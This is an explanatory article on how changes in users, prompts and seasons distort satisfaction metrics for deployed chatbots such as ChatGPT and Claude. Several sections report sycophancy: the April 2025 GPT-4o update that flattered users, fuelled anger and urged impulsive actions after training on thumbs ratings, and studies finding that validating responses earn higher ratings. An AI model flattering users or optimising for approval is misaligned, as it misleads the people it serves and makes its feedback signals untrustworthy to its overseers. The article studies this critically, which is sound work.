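# How changes in users and prompts distort satisfaction metrics for deployed chatbots

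## What satisfaction metrics measure and why the mix of users matters

Satisfaction metrics for a chatbot are numbers computed from real use as a proxy for whether people liked its answers. Companies such as OpenAI, which runs ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which runs Claude, collect them from production traffic, the conversations between users and a deployed model. The usual metrics are the share of positive ratings, the length of conversations and how often people come back. Product teams can use them to decide whether to release a new version of a model and to see how the release went.

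Each of these metrics is an average over that week's users and whatever they asked. It changes when the model changes, but it can also change when exams begin or when the app becomes popular in another country. This is a particular problem for detecting sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate the user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interests. A model that grows more sycophantic may well score higher. To notice that, a company has to work out how much of a change in its metrics came from the model and how much from its users.

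### How the metrics work

The approval rate, also called the thumbs-up ratio, is the number of thumbs-up ratings divided by all thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. If users leave 800 thumbs-up and 200 thumbs-down in a week, the approval rate is 80%, whether the chatbot gave 20,000 responses that week or two million. The feedback rate, which is the share of responses that receive any rating, is 5% in the first case and 0.05% in the second. Because people choose whether to rate, those who do may differ from those who don't.

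Both rates depend on whether the unit is a response or a conversation. Someone who presses thumbs-up ten times in one long chat counts ten times in a per-response rate and once in a per-conversation rate. *Beyond Turing* (2019), a paper on assessing dialogue systems, recommended thumbs icons for rating both single turns and the whole dialogue, with users answering on the spot rather than from memory.

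Ratings cover only the responses that users chose to rate, so researchers also infer satisfaction from the user's next message. A classifier, here a language model, reads that message and labels the previous answer. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025), a paper on developers' prompts, uses three labels: Satisfied for thanks or "Great!", Unsatisfied for a complaint or a new error caused by the last suggestion, and Cannot Judge for a new task without comment. One natural metric is the number of Satisfied labels divided by the total of Satisfied and Unsatisfied labels. Dividing by all messages instead gives a much lower figure, which also falls when users are just as satisfied but become terser.

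A user's next message helps show whether the bot's reply satisfied them. In *When Life Gives You Lemons, Make Cherryade* (2022), a classifier given only the conversation and the bot's reply detected satisfaction with about 75% balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on satisfied and on dissatisfied cases). Adding the user's next message raised this to about 95%, but users in that dataset had to explain what was wrong with a bad reply. Users of deployed chatbots usually don't have to, and on data from one such bot the gain was much smaller. Balanced F1, a related score, rose from 64.8 to 71.2, though the classifier had not been trained on that data.

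*WildFeedback* (2024) reports that GPT-4 identified signs of satisfaction with 91.7% accuracy, but precision (the share of flagged messages that really showed satisfaction) and recall (the share of all messages showing satisfaction that GPT-4 flagged) were both only around 73%. If all three figures describe the same messages, only about 15% of them showed signs of satisfaction, and most of the accuracy came from correctly leaving the others unflagged.

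Some labelling rules affect how sycophantic behaviour is scored. *WildFeedback* counts a user following the model's suggestions as satisfaction, whether or not the suggestions were good. *Reading Between the Lines* treats an apology from the model as evidence that the user had just expressed dissatisfaction, so a new version that apologises more readily could receive more Unsatisfied labels for the same user messages.

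Conversation length is the number of user messages in a conversation, usually reported as a mean or median. Neither longer nor shorter is always better. A long conversation may mean that the user is absorbed in a project or has failed four times to fix the same bug. According to OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), less time in the product is often a sign that it worked.

The same post describes paying attention to whether users return daily, weekly or monthly. A common form of the return rate is the share of users active on a given day who are active again the next day. The weekly and monthly versions use longer windows. By April 2025, the return rate had become an important measure inside OpenAI, according to *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), which drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees.

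### Why approval can rise with sycophancy

The user who gives a chatbot's answer a thumbs up or thumbs down is the same person who asked the question. Lambert (2025), in *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, quotes John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, who thinks sycophancy probably results when the same person writes the prompt and judges the answer. For example, someone who asks a chatbot who was right in a quarrel with their spouse has a stake in the answer that a stranger grading it would not have.

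Sycophancy in the narrow sense is agreement with a false claim, which a user who knows the facts can catch. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee et al., 2025) studies a broader kind, called social sycophancy, in which the model affirms the user's actions, perspective or self-image. The study used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum in which people asked whether they had behaved badly and the community answered yes. On average, the 11 models tested told the poster they were not at fault in 51% of cases.

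Cheng and colleagues then ran two preregistered experiments on how people react to sycophancy. In the first, 804 participants read about a hypothetical conflict and an AI response that either sided with them or told them they were in the wrong. In the second, 800 participants spent eight rounds discussing a real conflict from their own lives with a version of GPT-4o. In both experiments, participants rated the sycophantic responses about 9% higher in quality and rated their likelihood of using the model again for similar questions 13% higher. The sycophantic responses also left them more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship.

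Because participants were randomly assigned to models, this is good evidence on the direction of the effect, but it is weaker evidence on the size. In the live experiment, the researchers instructed the comparison model to treat the user's conduct as unreasonable and morally unacceptable, so the 9% is the gap between a model that sides with the user and one that condemns them. A routine update would change a chatbot's behavior much less than that. "Likelihood of using it again" was also a questionnaire answer, and nobody tracked whether participants came back.

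Evidence from production supports the same conclusion but is harder to interpret. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined Claude.ai conversations for "disempowerment potential", the risk that a conversation leads users to hold distorted beliefs, make value judgments that are not really their own, or act against their values. Sycophantic validation was the most common mechanism for potential belief distortion. Some users accepted ready-made scripts for their private lives with replies like "perfect", which a next-message classifier would probably score as satisfaction. In the data from users who rated responses, conversations that the researchers flagged as having moderate or severe disempowerment potential had thumbs-up rates above the baseline.

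Conversations with disempowerment potential may get higher ratings because of their subject, not because users reward being led astray. Disempowerment potential was concentrated in subjects like relationships and health, and people may rate conversations on those subjects more warmly than conversations about code, whatever the model answers. This is confounding: a third factor (the subject) is associated with both the suspected cause (the disempowering response) and the outcome (the thumbs rating), so its effect can be mistaken for an effect of the response. The experiments by Cheng and colleagues do not have this problem, because the subject of the conversation did not affect which model a participant talked to.

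### GPT-4o in April 2025

The best-documented case of satisfaction metrics missing sycophancy comes from OpenAI, which described it in two posts within about a week. GPT-4o was then the default model in ChatGPT. (OpenAI has since retired it.)

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how OpenAI trains the model first on example responses and then by reinforcement learning, in which several reward signals score the model's answers and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The April update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with other changes such as better use of memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the thumbs data probably amplified the effect because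 user feedback sometimes favours agreeable answers.

Before release, OpenAI ran offline evaluations, which test the model on stored prompts, and the results generally looked good. It also ran an A/B test, in which a small number of users got the new version while others kept the old one. Based on thumbs ratings, preferences between side-by-side answers, and usage patterns, the users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI decided to release it based on the evaluation and A/B test results.

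OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and finished it on Friday. By Sunday the company had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended, and late that night it changed the system prompt (the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation) to limit the damage. On Monday it began a full return to an earlier version, which took about 24 hours. According to OpenAI, the withdrawn model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

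In its first post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI wrote that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and paid too little attention to how people's interactions with ChatGPT evolve over time. In the second, it added that no evaluation in the release process tracked sycophancy and that the A/B test lacked the right signals to reveal it. OpenAI also wrote that its hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, with some testers more concerned about tone and style. But Hill and Valentino-DeVries, citing three employees, report that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had opened an internal channel to discuss sycophancy. They also report, citing four employees, that users in the A/B test were more likely to return daily to the version OpenAI later released.

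OpenAI does not attribute the problem to a change in who was using ChatGPT in either post, and there is little reason to suspect one, since an A/B test compares two versions over the same days. The metrics recorded, apparently correctly, that users liked the new version, and OpenAI wrongly took this to mean that the version was better. A change to a model can therefore cause a real rise in approval while making the model worse. A company that tracks its totals from month to month has this problem and a second one, because its users and their requests also change.

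OpenAI touched on the second difficulty in the same post, where it said one of its biggest lessons was that people had started to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it had seen less of even a year earlier. That is a change in the prompt mix, the shares of different kinds of requests. The user mix, the shares of different kinds of users, also changes. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* describes a user base that is becoming more global and diverse.

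### Shares and outcomes

A short formula keeps the two kinds of change apart. Divide the traffic into strata, groups of conversations alike in chosen features, such as coding requests from paying users. Write $p_t(k)$ for the share of period $t$'s traffic that falls in stratum $k$, and $m_t(k)$ for the average outcome there, for example its approval rate. The overall metric is then

$$M_t = \sum_k p_t(k)\, m_t(k)$$

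The formula follows from arithmetic and assumes nothing about users or models. If stratum $k$ holds $n_t(k)$ of the $N_t$ conversations, the outcomes in all strata add up to $\sum_k n_t(k)\, m_t(k)$, and dividing by $N_t$ gives the formula. Every conversation must fall in exactly one stratum, and the shares must be computed over the same units as the metric. The approval rate is an average over ratings, so $p_t(k)$ is the share of all ratings that came from stratum $k$. This differs from the stratum's share of conversations when conversations in some strata are rated more often than in others.

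Suppose first that only the shares change between periods 1 and 2, and each stratum's outcome stays at $m(k)$. Then

$$M_2 - M_1 = \sum_k \left[p_2(k) - p_1(k)\right] m(k)$$

Statisticians call this covariate shift, where a covariate is any recorded feature of an input. The mix of inputs changes, but the outcome for any given input stays the same. Because the shares add up to one in both periods, the gains and losses in brackets cancel, so the metric does not move if every stratum has the same average outcome. At most, it can move by the fraction of traffic that changed strata, multiplied by the gap between the highest and lowest $m(k)$. A company can use this limit to judge roughly whether a changed mix is large enough to explain what it sees.

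Now suppose the shares hold still and the outcomes change:

$$M_2 - M_1 = \sum_k p(k)\left[m_2(k) - m_1(k)\right]$$

$m$ can change because the model becomes more sycophantic or because it improves. It can also change because users react differently to the same model, as when the novelty wears off, a competitor's release raises expectations, or a redesign makes the thumbs-down button easier to find. The formula does not separate changes in the model from changes in users' reactions.

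The split also depends on how narrow the strata are. If "personal advice" is a single stratum and its content shifts from recipes to break-ups, its average outcome can change even though the model and the users' reactions have not. A change in the mix within the stratum then looks like a change in $m$.

Shares and outcomes often change together, especially around a new release, because publicity can bring in new users in the same week as the new model. The mix then confounds any before-and-after comparison. Sharma and colleagues had this problem with Claude.ai conversations that included user feedback. In these conversations, the prevalence of moderate or severe disempowerment potential appeared to rise between late 2024 and late 2025, particularly after May 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4. The new models could have caused the rise, which would be a change in $m$.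 Sharma and colleagues also list a shift in which users give feedback, which would be a change in $p$, and a change in how far people trust AI, which could alter both what they ask and how they respond to the answer. They do not attribute the rise to any particular model.

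## How users, tasks and seasons change

A chatbot's mix of users and prompts changes too quickly for a company to treat it as fixed. Over one year, about a fifth of ChatGPT's messages shifted from some kinds of task to others. On Claude, a shift nearly as large happens every weekend.

### A year of ChatGPT use

*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) analyzes one message from each of about 1.1 million conversations sampled from ChatGPT's consumer plans between May 2024 and June 2025. The researchers, from OpenAI, Duke and Harvard, used language models to sort the messages by topic and purpose so that no person had to read them.

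Between June 2024 and June 2025, the share of ChatGPT messages unrelated to paid work rose from 53% to 73%. Work messages more than tripled, from 213 million to 716 million a day, but non-work messages grew eightfold, from 238 million to 1.9 billion. Any satisfaction metric averaged over all messages therefore came to depend much more on non-work use.

The topics and what people wanted from an answer also changed. In the table, Asking means seeking information or advice, Doing means requesting a finished product such as an email or code, and Expressing covers messages that do neither.

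| Share of ChatGPT messages | Mid-2024 | Mid-2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Writing (including editing and translation) | 36% | 24% |
| Practical Guidance (including tutoring) | about 29% | about 29% |
| Seeking Information | 14% | 24% |
| Technical Help | 12% | about 5% |
| Multimedia | 2% | just over 7% |
| Asking | about 46% | 51.6% |
| Doing | about 46% | 34.6% |
| Expressing | just under 8% | 13.8% |

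The combined share of Writing and Technical Help fell by 19 percentage points as other topics grew. If approval differed by 10 points between the best- and worst-rated topics, a shift of that size could move overall approval by up to 1.9 points even if the model didn't change.

ChatGPT's users also changed. In its first few months, around 80% of the active users whose first names indicated a gender had typically masculine names. By June 2025 the figure was 48%. Between May 2024 and May 2025, growth was disproportionately high in countries with a GDP per person between $10,000 and $40,000. Among adults who stated their age, those under 26 sent nearly half of the messages, although the gap between age groups had narrowed somewhat.

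ChatGPT users with feminine names sent relatively more messages about Writing and Practical Guidance, while users with masculine names sent relatively more about Technical Help, Seeking Information and Multimedia. The growing share of users with feminine names should therefore have increased Writing's share of messages. Writing's share instead fell by a third, so a change in who was using ChatGPT can't be the main explanation for the drop.

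### Established users changed too

Chatterji and colleagues also grouped users into cohorts by the quarter in which they first used ChatGPT and followed each cohort's share of non-work messages. Newer cohorts had a higher share than older ones, but the share also rose within every cohort. Among people who had joined by mid-2024, it stayed very close to the share for all users. Chatterji and colleagues conclude that the move away from work came mainly from changing use within cohorts.

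If a company tried to hold its user mix constant by following only people who joined before a certain date, their prompts would still have shifted towards private matters almost as much as prompts overall did. Tracking only newcomers would also miss most of the change, because established users' prompts were shifting in the same direction.

A change within a cohort doesn't mean that each member changed. The figures count messages, so people who write more count for more, and a cohort's mix of messages shifts if its heaviest users have different interests from those who leave. Some work use may also have moved to ChatGPT's business plans, which the study excludes. Someone who began asking work questions from an employer's account instead would appear in this data to have stopped asking them.

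Messages per active user also grew within every cohort. Chatterji and colleagues attribute this to better models and to users slowly discovering new uses for existing models. If they are right, people's habits can keep changing long after a release, even when the model stays the same.

The study also excludes users who gave their age as under 18, users who opted out of sharing their messages for training, and logged-out users. Its data stop in mid-2025, when ChatGPT had about 700 million weekly users, so the shares in the table are evidence of how fast the mix can change but may describe today's mix poorly.

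### Changes that topic labels miss

Topic labels capture only changes that fit a predefined category. Seegmiller and Preum (2026), in *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, compared the text of the prompts directly, with a method they call LENS. They used the opening prompts of English conversations in WildChat, a public collection of prompts sent to OpenAI models between April 2023 and May 2024 by people who shared them in return for free access.

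One measure that Seegmiller and Preum used, MAUVE, turns each prompt into a list of numbers that reflects its content, sorts similar prompts into clusters and compares how often each cluster occurs in two samples. A score near 1 means the samples are alike, and a score near 0 means they hardly overlap. Pairs of samples drawn at random from WildChat scored 0.96 on average. Samples from different periods scored 0.54, and samples from different user groups, defined by when people had started and how much they wrote, scored 0.61. Samples from different places, such as California and Tokyo, scored 0.05.

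Seegmiller and Preum then tested whether such differences make a model's answers worse. For each of 192 pairings, they fine-tuned two copies of the same small model. They trained one copy on prompts and answers from an earlier period, another user group or another place, and the other, which they call the oracle, on data that matched the test prompts. Both copies answered the same 100 new prompts, and GPT-4o judged which answer was better. They did this with three base models.

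On average, the mismatched copy lost 73% of these comparisons. That is the share of contests lost, and it gives no indication of how much worse the losing answers were. The average also hides a large difference between the tests:

| What differed from the test prompts | Mismatched copy lost | Mismatched copy won |
|---|---|---|
| Period | 44% | 37% |
| User group | about 87% | 2% |
| Place | 88% | 1% |

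Part of this difference may come from the design of the tests. In the tests across time, the oracle trained on everything up to and including the test month, so some of its data came from the same months as the other copy's. In the tests across groups and places, the two copies trained on data from separate populations.

In the tests across time, prompts differed more and the mismatched copy lost more often as the gap in months widened. Across kinds of test, however, the difference between prompts predicted the loss rate poorly. Measured by MAUVE, prompts differed slightly less between user groups than between periods, but the loss rate was twice as high for user groups. A company could use a score like this to detect a change in its prompt mix, but it would still need ratings or other outcomes to work out how the change affected satisfaction. The models were small, with 7 to 14 billion parameters,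 and the judge was another model, so the loss rates are weak evidence about how users of a large general chatbot would react.

Seegmiller and Preum also read 30 representative pairs of prompts from different periods. The later prompts tended to be longer and give explicit instructions about format, while the earlier ones were more casual and exploratory. A request for a few sentences containing the word "impartial" and a request with a detailed template can both count as Writing. If requests with detailed templates become more common, topic shares don't show the change in the mix of prompts within the Writing stratum.

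### Weekdays, holidays and school terms

Some changes in the mix of conversations repeat every week. In the June edition of its Economic Index, a recurring study of how people use Claude, Anthropic (2026) found that personal use made up around 35% of conversations on weekdays and just under 50% at weekends. The figures cover ordinary chats and Cowork, a product for longer tasks. At weekends, people asked for less help with business letters, marketing texts and presentations, and more often wanted emotional support or advice about health and investments.

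OpenAI finished rolling out its sycophantic GPT-4o update on a Friday, so its first two full days of ratings fell on a weekend. Comparing those days with the Wednesday before would have mixed the effect of the new model with that of different conversations. Averaging over seven days, as Chatterji and colleagues do for their daily message counts, removes the weekly cycle but not yearly ones. On 14 April 2026, the day before the US filing deadline, tax questions were eight times as common on Claude as on an average day in May, and they dropped sharply on 16 April.

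In *It's About Time*, Costa-Gomes, Chen and colleagues (2025) found similar patterns over time in 37.5 million conversations with Microsoft's Copilot between January and September 2025. On desktop computers, Work and Career overtook Technology as the most common topic between 8 a.m. and 5 p.m. On phones, Health and Fitness was the most common topic at every hour. In August, Programming was more common than Games on weekdays and less common at weekends. Religion and Philosophy became more common during the night, and Relationships spiked on Valentine's Day.

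What people ask about depends on the device as much as the date. A company whose phone app grows faster than its website can expect more health questions, even if nobody's habits change. But Costa-Gomes and colleagues report each topic's rank, not its share of conversations, so we don't know how large these changes are. A topic can climb several places by gaining a fraction of a percentage point, and the top topic can double its share without changing rank.

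School terms should matter a good deal, since about 10% of ChatGPT messages are requests for tutoring or teaching. Journalists have for years treated the school calendar as the main seasonal influence on chatbot use. Fortune (2023) attributed a fall in ChatGPT use that summer to the school holidays, citing data scientist Sam Gilbert's finding that homework was second only to job applications in Google searches about ChatGPT.

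Giles (2025), in *ChatGPT use is picking up again*, reported that ChatGPT use fell from 97.4 billion tokens (chunks of text of about four characters each) on 27 May to an average of 36.7 billion a day in June. TechRadar (2025) reported a recovery to 78.3 billion on 18 September, when schools were back in session.

These token counts are poor evidence about ChatGPT. They come from OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to more than 300 models from over 60 providers (Aubakirova and Midha, 2025, *State of AI*). Futurism, whose article Giles drew on, acknowledged that the data do not reflect every ChatGPT user. They can cover only a small part of ChatGPT's traffic. ChatGPT's consumer plans handled about 2.6 billion messages a day in June 2025, so 36.7 billion tokens would allow about 14 tokens, or ten words, for each message and its answer combined. The reported drop also compares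 a single peak day with a monthly average, and a few developers running large jobs could produce such a peak.

The Copilot data are better evidence. Over the summer, schoolwork subjects such as "Science" and "Language Learning and Translation" became less common, while "Entertainment" rose in rank. The true seasonal change may be larger than the published data show, because Costa-Gomes and colleagues exclude educational accounts. The ChatGPT study similarly excludes users under 18.

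### The "lazy" GPT-4 of December 2023

In December 2023, when users were complaining that GPT-4 had become lazy, some suspected that the model's own behavior was seasonal. They thought it had learned from human writing that people work less before the holidays, and that it therefore did less work when its system prompt gave a date in December.

Rob Lynch, who worked at a legal data company, tested whether GPT-4 Turbo writes shorter answers when its system prompt is dated December instead of May. According to his account, reproduced on the programmer Simon Willison's blog, he gave the model the same coding task with each date and collected 477 answers for each. The average length was 4,298 for May and 4,086 for December, a difference of about 5%. The difference was highly significant in a t-test, which compares two averages.

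The claim did not hold up well. DailyAI's *Is ChatGPT becoming lazy and on a winter break?* describes a reply by Ian Arawjo, a postdoctoral researcher at Harvard. He argued that the t-test was invalid because the lengths were not normally distributed, and he found no significant difference using a test suited to such data. According to CIO Dive, some users had trouble reproducing the result. That is a better reason for doubt than Arawjo's objection to the t-test, which tolerates a good deal of non-normality with 477 answers in each group.

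Lynch's design still suited the question. Only the date differed between his two sets of answers, so a change in users or tasks could not have caused the difference. The complaints that prompted his test lacked this control, and people may have been asking GPT-4 for different work in December than in May.

### Launches and advertising

A product launch can change the mix of requests within days, and the change can last. After ChatGPT gained new image-generation features in spring 2025, Multimedia messages spiked in April and then settled well above their old level. Multimedia had the lowest satisfaction of any topic in the study by Chatterji and colleagues. OpenAI also released the sycophantic GPT-4o update that April, so comparing satisfaction in late April with an earlier month such as February would have combined the effects of the update and of a surge in requests that tended to disappoint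 people.

A new product can also take traffic away from a chatbot. Anthropic (2026) reported in the March edition of its Economic Index that, between August 2025 and February 2026, the share of computing and mathematical tasks fell by 18% on Claude.ai and rose by 14% in its API traffic. Much of that API traffic now comes from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. Chatterji and colleagues suggest that a similar move to coding tools may explain the fall in Technical Help on ChatGPT. If the people who leave are mostly professionals with hard problems, the chatbot's remaining coding questions will be easier on average, and the approval rate for its answers to them could rise even if the model hasn't improved.

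New features can change how people work as well as what they ask for. Between August and November 2025, the share of Claude.ai conversations in which people worked through a task with the model, rather than handing it over, rose 5 percentage points to 52%. Anthropic noted that it had made product changes in those months, such as adding file creation. Working through a task usually takes more messages, so this shift could lengthen the average conversation whether or not people were happier with the answers.

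Several of these causes coincided in February 2026. For its March report, Anthropic compared conversations from November 2025 with a sample from 5 to 12 February. Coursework had fallen from 19% to 12% of Claude.ai conversations, and personal use had risen from 35% to 42%. Students in some countries were on winter break. More people had started signing up, many of them casual users, and Anthropic's Super Bowl advertisements were bringing in first-time users during the sample week. Anthropic also released a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, at the same time. Anyone who compared satisfaction between the two samples could easily have attributed the effects of all these changes to the new model.

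Anthropic adds in a footnote that coursework fell by 12 points in countries where most students were on break and by 5 points where term was running. If coursework would have fallen by 5 points everywhere without the breaks, then the breaks explain about 2 points of the overall 7-point fall. That would mean the countries on break supplied about two-sevenths of the traffic, since coursework fell by 7 points more there than elsewhere. The published figures are rounded, so the effect of the breaks on the overall fall could easily be 1 or 3 points.

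Casual newcomers probably can't account for all of the rise in personal use either. Among the newest users, 44% of conversations were personal, against 38% among people who had signed up a year earlier. Even if a third of all conversations had moved from year-old accounts to new ones, personal use would have risen by only 2 points. The fall in coursework also automatically raised the other shares, which by itself would have taken personal use from 35% to about 38%. Together the two effects bring it to around 40%, but Anthropic measured 42%, so established Claude users may also have changed what they asked for.

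## Why ratings and conversation length depend on who is asking and for what

Changing the mix of users or prompts affects a satisfaction metric only if some kinds of conversation score higher than others. On ChatGPT, scores differ widely between topics, and answer quality probably explains only part of the difference. Ratings also depend on which users choose to leave them and on how people write, which differs between chatting and fixing code.

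### Satisfaction by task

Chatterji and colleagues estimated satisfaction with ChatGPT by having GPT-5 read the user's next message and label each exchange Good, Bad or Unknown. Good exchanges were about three times as common as Bad ones in late 2024 and more than four times as common by July 2025.

The ratio of Good to Bad exchanges varied much more between topics. Self-Expression, which covers chitchat, relationships and role play, averaged more than seven Good exchanges for every Bad one, compared with 2.7 for Technical Help and 1.7 for Multimedia. Asking messages also had a substantially higher ratio than Doing or Expressing messages.

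If the ratio of Good to Bad labels is $r$ to one, the share of labelled exchanges that were Good is $r/(1+r)$. This share is about 88% for Self-Expression, 73% for Technical Help and 63% for Multimedia. The top and bottom categories are 25 points apart, so the overall share rises by one point whenever 4% of labelled exchanges shift from Multimedia to Self-Expression, even if the model stays the same.

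Expressing messages scored lower than Asking messages, even though Self-Expression was the best-rated topic. One possible reason is that complaints like "that's still wrong" may count as Expressing, since they neither ask for information nor request a product, and users often follow them with another complaint. The low score for Expressing would then partly reflect conversations that had already gone badly.

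The measure may also work differently from task to task. People chatting about their day tend to write warm replies whatever they think of the chatbot, and a classifier can mistake the warmth for satisfaction. People debugging code paste in error messages. *Reading Between the Lines*, a study of a coding assistant used inside Google, found that its classifier often mistook these for negative sentiment, so the researchers added a step to score only the words the person had written. OpenAI did not disclose the prompt for its Good/Bad classifier, so outsiders can't check how it handles such messages.

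Around 7% of messages from Google's developers were negative and 1% were positive, whereas on ChatGPT, Good exchanges outnumbered Bad ones by four to one. The two classifiers had different instructions, which could explain some of the difference. But developers also have to ask for the corrections they need, while thanking the chatbot is optional. A product used mostly for that kind of work will therefore tend to score poorly on a measure built from follow-up messages.

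Topic doesn't explain every difference in ratings. Claude conversations with disempowerment potential received high ratings, and Sharma and colleagues report that this pattern was consistent across all topics, although they publish only the combined figures. That makes topic a less likely explanation, but conversations on the same topic can still differ in ways that affect their ratings.

### How far to trust the ChatGPT labels

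Chatterji and colleagues checked their classifiers against human annotators on messages from WildChat. For the Good/Bad labels, the annotators saw the user's message, the user's next message and a one-sentence summary of what came before, but not the chatbot's answer. The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two raters agree no more often than expected by chance and 1 when they always agree.

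| Label | Agreement between two humans | Agreement between classifier and most common human label |
|---|---|---|
| Related to work or not | 0.66 | 0.83 |
| Asking, Doing or Expressing | 0.60 | 0.74 |
| Topic | 0.47 | 0.56 |
| Good, Bad or Unknown | 0.20 | 0.14 |

The classifier did barely better than chance on satisfaction, scoring 0.14 (95% confidence interval 0.01 to 0.27) in a test of only 149 messages. Chatterji and colleagues kept the classifier because they think the low figures mainly reflect how hard it is to infer satisfaction from text.

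The design of the test may have made it even harder. In *Reading Between the Lines*, two annotators who could read the assistant's replies reached a kappa of 0.72. But they labelled equal numbers of messages that the classifier had called positive, neutral and negative, and a balanced sample makes a high kappa easier to reach.

As another check, Chatterji and colleagues looked at roughly 60,000 ChatGPT answers that had received both a thumbs rating and a follow-up message. Of the ratings, 86% were thumbs-up. After a thumbs-up, the follow-up was 9.5 times as likely to be labeled Good as Bad, while after a thumbs-down the two labels were about equally likely.

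The classifier therefore detects some difference in satisfaction, but a single Bad label is weak evidence that the user was dissatisfied. Out of 100 rated answers, 86 have a thumbs-up and 14 a thumbs-down. If every follow-up were labeled either Good or Bad, about 8 of the 86 and 7 of the 14 would be Bad, so more than half of the Bad labels would belong to answers that users had liked. Counting the Unknown labels raises that share, because they split roughly evenly between thumbs-up and thumbs-down and so remove a larger fraction of the thumbs-down answers.

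Errors like these can make topics look more alike than they are. Suppose that thumbs ratings are always right and that the classifier errs equally often in every topic. It then labels satisfied users Good about 90.5% of the time and dissatisfied users Good 50% of the time. If a share $s$ of users are satisfied, the share of Good labels is

$$g = 0.905\,s + 0.5\,(1-s)$$

Solving for $s$ gives about 93% for Self-Expression, 57% for Technical Help and 32% for Multimedia. These gaps are much larger than the gaps between the labels. But the classifier may well err more often in favour of friendly chat than of debugging, in which case the true gaps are smaller. The available data aren't enough to determine how large they are.

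### Who presses the buttons

Few users rate anything. In the Google data, thumbs ratings covered 0.6% of responses and 2% of conversations. For ChatGPT, the 60,000 rated answers came from a sample of one in 10,000 conversations over a year. At the message volumes in the study, that sample would contain around 50 million user messages, which suggests that users rated roughly 0.1% of answers, or slightly more if ratings without a follow-up message are included.

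Users can rate chatbots much more often in a research demonstration. *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (Xu, Ju and colleagues, 2023) analysed more than 227,000 conversations with BlenderBot 3, a chatbot that Meta opened to adults in the United States in August 2022. Users rated about 4% of its messages, but 19% of conversations contained at least one rating and 31% of users left at least one.

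A low feedback rate would do little harm if satisfied and dissatisfied users were equally likely to rate. Suppose that 80% of users are satisfied, and that 1% of satisfied users click thumbs-up while 2% of dissatisfied users click thumbs-down. Out of 10,000 users, 80 click thumbs-up and 40 click thumbs-down, so the approval rate is 66.7%. If these users were replaced by a population that was just as satisfied, but whose satisfied and dissatisfied members were equally likely to rate, the approval rate would be 80%. It would rise by 13 points with no change in satisfaction.

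The feedback rate may not reveal the change in users either. In the first population, 120 of the 10,000 users click, or 1.2%, and the same percentage of the second population might click.

In general, if $s$ is the share of satisfied users, $a$ the rate at which they click and $b$ the rate at which dissatisfied users click, the approval rate $A$ satisfies

$$\frac{A}{1-A} = \frac{s}{1-s}\cdot\frac{a}{b}$$

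Approval depends on the ratio between the click rates for positive and negative ratings. An interface change that doubles both rates does not change approval, but one that only makes it easier to complain lowers it.

The BlenderBot data suggest that the factor of two in this example is realistic. Crowdworkers judged samples of the bot's messages as good or bad, including messages that users had liked, disliked or not rated. Combining their verdicts with the number of messages of each kind gives these approximate rates:

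| Crowdworkers' verdict | Thumbs-up | Thumbs-down | Any rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good message | 2.0% | 1.2% | 3.3% |
| Bad message | 1.1% | 5.8% | 6.8% |

Users were about twice as likely to rate a bad message as a good one. By these figures, 82% of the messages were good, but only about half of the ratings were thumbs-up. If users had agreed with the crowdworkers about every message they rated, approval would have been 68%, so selective rating accounts for about 14 points of the gap and disagreement for the remaining 20 or so. Users gave a thumbs-down to more than a third of the good messages they rated, perhaps because they wanted something from the conversation that a crowdworker couldn't know about.

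How often crowdworkers agree with users' ratings varies between samples. *BlenderBot 3* (2022) reports that in an earlier evaluation of a smaller version of the bot, crowdworkers agreed with 70% of users' likes and 79% of their dislikes. In later data from the larger version, they agreed with 90% of the likes but only about half of the dislikes. The meaning of a thumbs-down can evidently change with the model and the people using it.

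Some users also rate messages less often than others. Xu and colleagues classed a conversation as adversarial if a safety filter flagged more than 5% of its messages. About a quarter of the conversations were adversarial, and they contained 29% of the bot's messages but received only about 20% of the ratings. An influx of people trying to provoke a chatbot would therefore affect its approval rate less than their share of the traffic suggests.

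Cooper and Zafiroglu (2024), in *Constraining Participation*, surveyed 526 ChatGPT users in May 2023 about their use of the feedback buttons. Daily users were more likely than others to have given a thumbs rating, though the association was weak. People who had used AI or data science tools before were more likely to have left written comments. Respondents who had never used any of the feedback features most often said they didn't know about them. Although 76% of respondents had given a thumbs rating, this isn't an estimate of how many ChatGPT users do so, because Cooper and Zafiroglu set out to recruit people who had given feedback.

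If daily users are more likely to rate an answer, they have a disproportionate effect on the approval rate, because they also receive more answers. Many casual new users who have never noticed the rating buttons could greatly change a chatbot's traffic while barely changing its approval rate.

People who leave negative comments aren't always dissatisfied. *Integrating Multi-Label Classification and Generative AI for Scalable Analysis of User Feedback* (2026) compares the tone of comments in two opt-in product surveys with the scores the same people gave. Positive comments went with high scores, but many people who gave high scores also left negative comments, probably because they hoped someone would fix the problem. For web reviews and ratings generally, *Bias-Aware Design for Informed Decisions* (2022) describes how people with very good or very bad experiences tend to respond more often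 than people with moderate ones. Where this happens, approval ratings provide little information about merely adequate answers, which may be most of them.

The sample of raters can also change because the model improves. Sharma and colleagues point out that users have fewer basic failures to complain about when models are better. As ratings of those failures disappear, conversations about sensitive personal matters make up a larger share of the rated ones, even if they are no more common in overall traffic.

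### Rating habits and politeness

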